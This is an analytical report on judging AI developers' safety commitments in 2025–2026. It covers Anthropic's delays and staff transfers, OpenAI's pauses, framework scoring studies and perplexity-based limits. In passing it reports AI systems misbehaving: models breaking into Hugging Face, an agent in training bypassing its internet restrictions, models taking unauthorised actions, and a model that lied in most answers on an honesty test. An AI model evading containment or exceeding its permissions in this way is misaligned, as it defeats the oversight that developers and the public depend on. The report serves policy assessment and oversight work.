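The two documents probably describe the same delay, though this is also an inference. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model, and the lengths and dates are consistent.

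If it is right, the decision to delay was at least five weeks old by 30 November, so Amodei was mostly reporting past action, and less of the essay was new than the headlines suggested. The new promise was to extend the delay if safety progress was insufficient in January. A list of Anthropic's commitments should include the delay once, with the October date, and the promise to extend it as a separate entry.

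### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promises to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. According to Mynavi News, safety and security research is exempt only once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei described the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model.

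Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Fourteen days is 16% to 23% of that, and Diario TI reported that he admits it is much less than his proposed law would require.

Reports differ on how many of Anthropic's measures are experiments. Diario TI wrote that Amodei presents all of them as experiments and none as a permanent commitment. Mynavi News and Tech Trenches use the word only for the 14-day wait. The narrower version is more plausible, because Amodei introduces the measures collectively as actions already taken and "first steps", and a repaired security flaw or a completed transfer is hardly an experiment. Because the wait is described as an experiment, Anthropic could drop it after one model without breaking its word, as long as it had really tried it.

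To check a 14-day wait, the assessor first has to know when training ended. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If researchers use that checkpoint for capability work during the last two weeks of training, the wait will achieve little. A rule that also covered late checkpoints would prevent this.

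The effect of a delay also depends on the baseline. A 14-day rule adds four days if safety tests already keep a new model away from capability researchers for ten days, but the full two weeks if those researchers normally start using it right away.

Then someone has to decide which research is exempt. Suppose an engineer asks the new model to find faults in Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments. This is a realistic case, because Anthropic is reviewing those environments and its pretraining data to improve alignment. Like OpenAI's work on reward hacking, finding the faults would probably make the next model both safer and a better product. Whether the rule allows the engineer's request depends on how strictly it is read.

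Tech Trenches concedes that the essay suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but objects that Amodei does not say who will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the model or publish the record. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic could address it with little effort. Each job must already specify which model it uses in order to run. If staff also recorded the purpose of each job, an evaluator could read a random sample and report how many looked like capability research.

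### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had slowed down earlier in the year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the August measures. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI barred frontier models in its research clusters from any work in which they could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed workloads one at a time before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but smaller training runs continued. A significant number of workloads involving Astra, the unreleased model with possibly critical cyber capabilities, stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

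The two-week pause is the only one of these measures with a number, and news organisations disagreed about what it covered. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, wrote that it applied to Astra models. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development to shore up safety*, also described it as a pause on Astra, and spoke on 24 August as if it were still in progress. But five days earlier ARY News (2026), in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, had reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks and then resumed it, while much of the work on Astra remained suspended. This version is more convincing because it matches Help Net Security's account and explains how a two-week pause could be over while Astra was still restricted. On this account, the pause had already ended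 when the public heard of it, so it was not a promise about what OpenAI would do next.

OpenAI would not tell reporters when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. 刘 reported that Altman still expected to launch new models soon and said the pause would affect later releases, so customers would notice nothing at first, as with Anthropic's delay.

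In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It permanently ended the affected run. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause applied only to internal development, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

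The table compares the terms of these measures with those of Anthropic's delay.

| Measure | What stopped | Stated length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Start of pretraining for the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI has hardened and tested its research environments and expanded monitoring |
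| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | None | OpenAI has validated its safeguards and has more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | A significant number of workloads | None | OpenAI has moved and upgraded the environments |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | None | OpenAI has confirmed that the network gap is closed and done more adversarial testing |

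A measure without a number can sometimes be easier to check than one with a number. OpenAI gave no length for its September pause, but one of its conditions for restarting was that it had closed a particular gap in its network. An outside security tester could check whether it had. The other condition, more adversarial testing, is looser because OpenAI did not say how much. Anthropic's delay has a minimum length, but after that it ends when the company is satisfied. An assessor who knew the start and end dates could therefore verify more about the length of the delay in Anthropic's case, but with access to OpenAI's network could verify more about whether that company had a good reason to restart.

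Outsiders can only put rough limits on the length of the pause that OpenAI announced on 25 September. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, describes the pause in the past tense but gives no end date. Diario TI mentions that OpenAI had by then classified the self-improvement abilities of its model GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that at least some evaluation had restarted. So the full pause probably lasted less than ten weeks, and it may have lasted only a few days.

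OpenAI's pauses vary in how much they add to its existing commitments. Its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development at the "Critical" level, so OpenAI was keeping an earlier promise when it restricted Astra. The restrictions are good evidence that the framework affected a real decision, but they aren't a further commitment. Harrison Dupré reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. An assessor would need both versions to tell whether OpenAI had met the original conditions for resuming work or changed them.

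OpenAI deserves more credit for pausing all the other runs in September than for stopping the one in which the agent had escaped its restrictions, which almost any careful company would have done. Anthropic's delay may look more voluntary because no incident prompted it, but Anthropic has also stopped work in response to incidents. In August it suspended some cyber tests and high-risk training environments after its models had taken unauthorised actions, and it later resumed most of the training, according to *Axios* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. A comparison of only the companies' statements of 30 November would leave out these suspensions.

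### Counting the people who moved

More detail is available about Anthropic's staff transfers than about most. Mynavi News reported that the dozens of technical staff who had already moved came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. According to Diario TI, the more than 100 still to move include leaders of capability work. Knowing the former teams is useful because it shows that at least some of these people had been building more capable models.

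The total number of people who moved is still unclear. In September, 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had transferred about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams. These may be mostly the same people as in the other reported figures, "dozens" and "more than 100", which add up to roughly 150. If they are a separate group, the total is about 300. The different job descriptions suggest separate groups, but an assessor shouldn't add the figures together without asking Anthropic.

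Even a reliable headcount means little without the company's total technical staff. A group of 150 people is 15% of a technical staff of 1,000 but only 3% of a staff of 5,000. The size of the existing safety staff matters just as much. Adding 150 people would quadruple a safety staff of 50 but increase a staff of 600 by only a quarter.

The assessor also has to know how long people will stay. A transfer of 150 people for two months provides 300 person-months of work, while a transfer of 30 people for two years provides 720. A short transfer could also end just as people have learned the job, since an expert in reinforcement learning may need months to become useful in computer security.

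A job description is necessary because "safety" covers very different work. Nearly everyone would count an engineer who protects the weights from thieves. Reliability engineers mostly keep a service running, which is valuable to customers but has little to do with catastrophic risk. If half of the 150 product engineers went to reliability, only the other 75 count as safety staff. A developer could publish how many people work in each role without naming anyone or revealing any research.

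Seniority can matter more than any of these numbers. Losing the person who designs training runs may slow a capability team more than losing ten junior engineers, and that person may also spot dangers that a newcomer would miss. The reported transfer of capability leaders is therefore significant, although outsiders don't know how many leaders it involves.

Whether the company gave up capability work depends on whether it replaces the staff who moved, either with new hires or with AI. According to Anthropic's own index, cited in Tech Trenches, its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As that share grows, moving people away from capability work will slow it less. AI may also help the people who moved, so the transfer could benefit safety more even as it slows capability work less.

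OpenAI's safety response in August is harder to measure. Mia Glaese, who oversees alignment and model evaluations there, told Ruwitch that it had been "an all-hands-on-deck effort". The phrase suggests that many people were involved, but an assessor can't learn from it how many there were, which teams they came from or when they would return to their usual work. Anthropic deserves credit for giving figures specific enough to question, though they don't show that it moved more people than OpenAI did.

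### 18,000 repaired flaws

Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 internal security issues found and fixed is one of the hardest numbers in its announcement to interpret, because it doesn't show how many issues there were to begin with. The company has dealt with nearly all of them if there were 18,500, but only a tenth if there were 180,000. A high count can mean that Anthropic searched unusually well, that its systems were in unusually bad condition, or both.

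Two teams can estimate how many flaws in a system remain undiscovered by searching it independently and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds 200 flaws and the second finds 150, with 120 on both lists. The first team has found 120 of the second team's 150, or 80%, so it has probably found about 80% of all the flaws. That implies a total of about 250. Together the teams have found 230, which leaves about 20.

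Now suppose only 30 flaws are on both lists. The first team has found just 20% of what the second team found, which implies a total of 1,000. The teams know of 320, so about 680 remain. The system is in a far worse state, even though the number of flaws found has risen from 230 to 320.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are harder to find than others, and two teams with the same software will tend to miss the same ones. Their lists will then overlap too much, and the estimate of the number of remaining flaws will be too low. Even so, a rough estimate with these limits explained would be more informative than a count of repairs alone.

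The number of unfixed flaws also changes over time. Diario TI reported that Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own. This reduces its dependence on other companies' security, but new code brings new flaws. A company that fixes 1,000 flaws a month while adding 1,200 has 200 more unfixed flaws each month, even as its total number of fixes grows.

Severity matters too, because thousands of the repairs could be to minor settings, while a single serious flaw could let someone copy the weights. As a second defence, Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, so that a flaw elsewhere in the company is less likely to expose the weights.

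## How can a policy without numbers be assessed?

An outsider can score a written policy by comparing its wording with a standard, even though the policy has no totals or dates to calculate with. The score measures what a company has promised, and other evidence is needed to find out whether the company keeps those promises.

### Turning a text into a score

Scoring a text takes six steps:

1. Choose a standard. It might be a law, a government's list of good practices, or the way another dangerous industry manages its risks.
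2. Split the standard into criteria that a reader can judge one at a time. "Good governance" is too broad, but "a named executive is responsible for risk" is narrow enough.
3. Write down what earns each mark before anyone starts scoring.
4. Have several people score every policy without seeing one another's marks.
5. Compare the marks, go back to the wording wherever they differ, and settle on a final score.
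6. Publish each score with the relevant passage and the reason for the mark.

Suppose one criterion is whether a company promises to pause if its safeguards fail. Scorers give 0 for no mention, 1 for "may pause" and 2 for "will pause". One company writes that it "will pause where appropriate". One scorer gives it 2 for the firm verb and another gives it 1 for the loose condition. Neither has misread the policy, but the rubric has no rule for this wording, so the team has to write one and rescore every policy with a similar clause.

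If people who score the policies separately mostly agree, the rubric is probably clear enough for others to use. Their agreement doesn't show that a company that meets the criteria is safe, or that the criteria are the right ones, because scorers can also agree on something irrelevant, such as how many pages each policy has.

Agreement can also look better than it is when most marks are zero. Suppose two people score 100 criteria, and each gives a zero to 80 of them and a pass to 20. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 criteria (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84, they are only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.5.

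### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk. They derived 65 criteria from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapts to AI the risk management used in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

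Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible marks, from 0% if the company never mentions the subject to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A company that writes "we may consider" gets a lower mark than one that writes "we will". The researchers read only the frameworks, not research papers or the reports that accompany new models, because a practice described in a research paper may have been a single experiment and large companies publish far more than small ones.

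One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. The final agreement therefore came partly from the procedure, and doesn't show that four people working separately would have given the same marks. The team made up for some of this by publishing more than 100,000 words of reasons, covering all 780 marks.

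A reader can use those reasons to challenge a mark. For example, xAI and OpenAI both received 50% for their commitments to halt if their safeguards fail, although xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". A reader who thinks "may" deserves a lower mark can change it and recalculate.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was second with 33%. A one-point lead means very little, because moving three of the 65 criteria from 25% to 50% would add more than a point if all criteria counted equally. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

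Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, with only 22%. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent, but none combines it with a probability. OpenAI, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't specify how likely such harm would have to be for the company to stop. An executive who accepted a chance of 1 in 100 a year and one who accepted only 1 in a million would both be following the policy.

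Stelling and colleagues hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, which may seem unfair, but they call their standard aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by using wording that competitors have already published.

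The gap between the median and this ceiling is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%. Companies in other industries have had risk officers and board committees for decades, so an AI developer can copy them. In risk analysis even the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do it well. The ceiling may also be a little too high, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the highest mark went to a company outside the five leading developers. A company with weaker models may find it easy to make a bold promise that it doesn't expect to have to keep.

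### How the standard drives the score

In October 2023 the British government published 42 good practices for frontier developers and asked six companies to publish their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 that included researchers from Cambridge and Oxford, quickly compared the policies with the practices. They gave a company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it possibly met and 0 for each it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently scored and checked each item. The group also released its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 82%.

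| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, British good practice, 2023 | Stelling and colleagues, established risk management, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 21% |

The 2023 and 2025 assessments scored different things, so the lower scores in 2025 are not evidence that the companies became less careful. In 2023 a company could earn points for doing safety research, a practice so broad that all six met it, and for things like the physical security of its data centres. SaferAI later scored only safety frameworks, which five of the six had not yet published in 2023. Meta ranked last in 2023, partly because the British list favours controls that are hard to apply to models anyone can download. It overtook Google DeepMind in 2025 because its framework describes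 threats in more detail and Google DeepMind's has more optional wording. Raters who also count research and other conduct, including the Future of Life Institute, rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

Even with the same standard, the weight given to each area can decide which developer ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI in SaferAI's governance scores by 49% to 35%, but OpenAI does better at identifying and analysing risks. If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead overall by 33% to 32%.

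Scoring can also penalise a company for writing unclearly. In 2023, Anthropic lost points on checking its training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users, so its practice may have been better than its answer suggested.

METR compared the twelve frameworks without scoring them. Its researchers recorded whether each framework contained certain elements and quoted the relevant passages. By that test all twelve companies provide for oversight, while SaferAI's governance scores for them ranged from 7% to 49%. Both results can be right, because a provision can be present but very weak. METR's approach is harder to dispute and gives companies less to boast about, but it doesn't distinguish a company that "may" use a threshold from one that must use it.

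### Testing a single clause

An assessor can judge whether a particular promise constrains anyone by asking of each clause who acts, what triggers the action, when it is due, and what would count as a breach. A total score is too coarse to show this.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable. In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The table applies the four questions to both.

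| Question | Google DeepMind's updates | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The clause names nobody | Anthropic, with approval from its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| On what trigger? | Someone decides that monitoring has made an update necessary | Time since the last report |
| By when? | No date | Six months at the latest |
| What would count as a breach? | Nothing, because "may" allows the company not to act | Seven months without a report |

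Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes its report on time. Its clause isn't necessarily more valuable than Google DeepMind's, since Anthropic could publish a poor report on time while Google DeepMind updated its safety cases promptly and well. But Google DeepMind could have worded its commitment more firmly. Stelling and colleagues point out that, in the previous version of its framework, it wrote that the safety case "will be updated".

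Anthropic's policy has loose clauses too. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so but won't necessarily delay a model. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Outsiders can't check whether it met this deadline unless they know when it made that determination.

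### OpenAI's principles of 30 November

OpenAI's statement does poorly on the same four questions, partly because most of it is a proposal for the whole industry. Its first principle would set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI doesn't say who would set the limits or where they would start. The limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow, but OpenAI doesn't say whose confidence matters. Nothing OpenAI could do today would clearly breach the principle. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

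The second principle is more definite because it sets an order. Developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI adds that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It does not say where the threshold is, how much monitorability is enough, or who would judge the demonstration.

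The word "sufficient" is a familiar problem in OpenAI's policies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the company's 2025 framework, praised the clearer structure but complained that the sections on safeguards mostly lack any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI uses the word "commitment" only at the end of the statement, where it writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is the strongest sentence, because it applies to OpenAI itself and allows no exceptions. It is also almost impossible to check in time, because people might disagree about whether they were losing control until it was too late to stop.

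Proposing shared limits makes sense because a limit that only OpenAI observed would not bind its competitors. But OpenAI could have set itself a temporary limit while it negotiated a common one. An assessor should record the two principles as proposals and check later whether OpenAI accepts a specific version of them.

### What perplexity measures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already described a more specific version in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and on what they must achieve before crossing it.

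When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a 1 in 4 chance every time would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In general, for a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token:

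perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln p) / N)

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which falls towards zero as predictions improve. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model, while ability increased enormously.

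It would be hard to compare these figures with another company's. OpenAI measured them on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see, and the result also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 120 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8. Developers could avoid both problems by using the same text and dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would first have to agree on the text.

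Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between the two models. OpenAI therefore proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

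Another difficulty is that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects small improvements near that minimum to bring larger increases in intelligence. If regulators set limits at equal intervals, each step could therefore permit a bigger increase in ability than the one before.

A limit needs a value that the developer promises not to cross, an agreed way of measuring it, and a condition for moving on, so publishing these figures doesn't set one. Pachocki suggests a possible condition, a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He doesn't promise that OpenAI will stop at 0.70, though one more sentence saying so would have turned his forecast into a quantified commitment.

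The figures are still useful, and OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by releasing them. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and said that Anthropic prefers to rely on capability tests but has not named a specific alternative measure.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

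Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained the change in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He said Anthropic had hoped its pledge would lead to legislation or a treaty, but neither had come. He didn't think the company would have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all" if it stopped training frontier models while others continued.

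Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was more worried about the effect on Anthropic's own judgement. If its staff found that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to accept a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. He also thought the goals were too ambitious to be useful, and said that as a runner he went faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record.

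In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepted that the world gains little if Anthropic holds back a model while a competitor releases something just as dangerous, but he thought Anthropic should have said it "will not" commit alone, rather than that it "cannot". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company had abandoned many commitments, and wrote in a second post that people had relied on them when making important decisions. The warning in the earlier versions is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a weaker one against the charge that it misled people, since Karnofsky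 himself conceded that it had been easy to think the policy was binding.

His argument about pressure also applies to every threshold with serious consequences, including those in OpenAI's framework. Two ways to relieve the pressure are to remove the consequences or to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had done so. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The company may have seen that its tests no longer worked, or it may have wanted to avoid the consequences of failing them, and the dates fit both explanations.

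Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay then lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has no duty to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This gap matters because Anthropic says it is preparing for that situation.

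Anthropic added some requirements. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers already impose. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, when it wrote in its revised framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence drew criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, any adjustment must not increase overall risk.

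How much the condition protects depends on the baseline OpenAI uses to measure added risk. The competitor's release will already have raised the risk, and if OpenAI measures from that higher level, it may find that its own model adds little. The condition would be much harder to meet if OpenAI measured from the level before the release.

Stelling and colleagues found provisions similar to OpenAI's in Anthropic's 2025 policy and in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Together, such clauses could let one careless company lower the standard for everyone, because each developer that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. A shared standard like the one OpenAI now proposes would reduce both problems if the careless company also had to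 follow it.

### How to treat a revision

An assessor should compare the old and new versions clause by clause, because a company can tighten and loosen its policy on the same day. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic committed to disclosing any redactions in its public risk reports, but it also stopped promising the full reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. The number of revisions is a poor guide to their effect. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by then, but some of the changes were only clarifications.

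An assessor should also consider whether a company explains changes to its policy. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025, and had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained these changes, whereas Anthropic published long explanations of its own changes. An explanation may improve an assessor's opinion of the company, but it doesn't make the remaining commitments stronger. The assessor should judge past conduct by the text in force at the time, score the new text for what it contains, and list any dropped commitment as withdrawn.

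An assessor should also check which document the law applies to. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect, and Gallagher found it much thinner than the voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but described its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). In both cases, an assessor who reads only the voluntary policy could overestimate how much a regulator can enforce.

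### Should thresholds have numbers?

A numerical threshold makes it harder for a company to dispute later what its commitment meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. No independent body could settle the dispute.

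xAI did use a number. In August 2025 it wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model for coding. A later model scored 49%. The number let outsiders spot the problem immediately, but it did not settle which models the rule covered. The 49% also shows a weakness of any fixed limit, because a company can adjust a model until it just passes the test without making it much more honest in general.

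The argument for flexible wording is that nobody yet knows which numbers to choose. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a safety margin for models trained with six times the effective compute, but the company later admitted that its methods couldn't predict that far with confidence. It has also struggled to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It chose a doubling of the rate of progress, then had to clarify that this meant progress in AI abilities rather than researchers' productivity. In its example, models that normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year would improve by a factor of 81 at the doubled rate. In July it revised the definition again and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

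California's law lets companies choose the content of their frameworks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks this may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but would give the job to an independent body, as in accounting, instead of to the companies.

A developer that is unsure where to set a threshold can publish a provisional number, explain how unsure it is, and change it when the evidence changes, which is better than never giving a number. Google DeepMind instead removed a number it had already given. It once defined one of its thresholds as substantially faster AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024, and then replaced this with faster progress than "historical rates". An outsider who learned that progress had reached 2.5 times the 2020–2024 rate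 would have known that the threshold had been met under the old wording, but not whether it had been met under the new.

Numbers are easiest to justify for procedures, because anyone can check whether a deadline was met. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months, and it disclosed that it had once finished three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. This argument is reasonable, and outsiders could judge it because they knew both intervals and the length of the delay. For capability thresholds, a developer could keep its freedom to revise but promise that no change will apply to a model it is already training. It could then learn from experience but couldn't relax a rule just as a model was about to break it.

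## How do analysts check whether promises were kept?

A company may ignore an excellent safety framework, or test its models thoroughly every month under a vague one. Analysts therefore need to score conduct separately from policy, using different evidence. Anyone can read a published policy, but the company holds the test results, access records and compute logs that would show whether it followed the policy. Most analysts can score only the conduct that a company has chosen to describe, or that a leak, lawsuit or accident has exposed.

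Suppose two companies promise to test every model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. One runs the tests but publishes nothing, and the other runs no tests. Only the second company broke its promise, but both get full marks for policy and zero for conduct because neither published test results.

### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The most thorough assessment of conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in July 2024.

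The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found company documents showing that it had done what the indicator describes. It scored 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. They used only what companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly because this let each company control its own score.

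Two researchers independently made all 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest. If each researcher gave a 1 about as often as 1s appear in the final scores, the two would have agreed on about half the decisions by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only about 0.5. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

The mean score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four indicators. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

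| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by red teams, who try to make a model misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
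| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The security average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The detailed table gives Palantir, a data analysis company, three points that the text does not, which exactly accounts for the difference. Security ranks last with either figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators, while at least ten companies met none.

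Part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from how the researchers treated promises that didn't apply. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and they received the full four points for labelling because they had nothing to label. Apple, which has both kinds of model, earned four points in total. But companies that largely don't develop models scored zero for security if they published nothing about protecting weights, even though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the security commitment made little sense for them.

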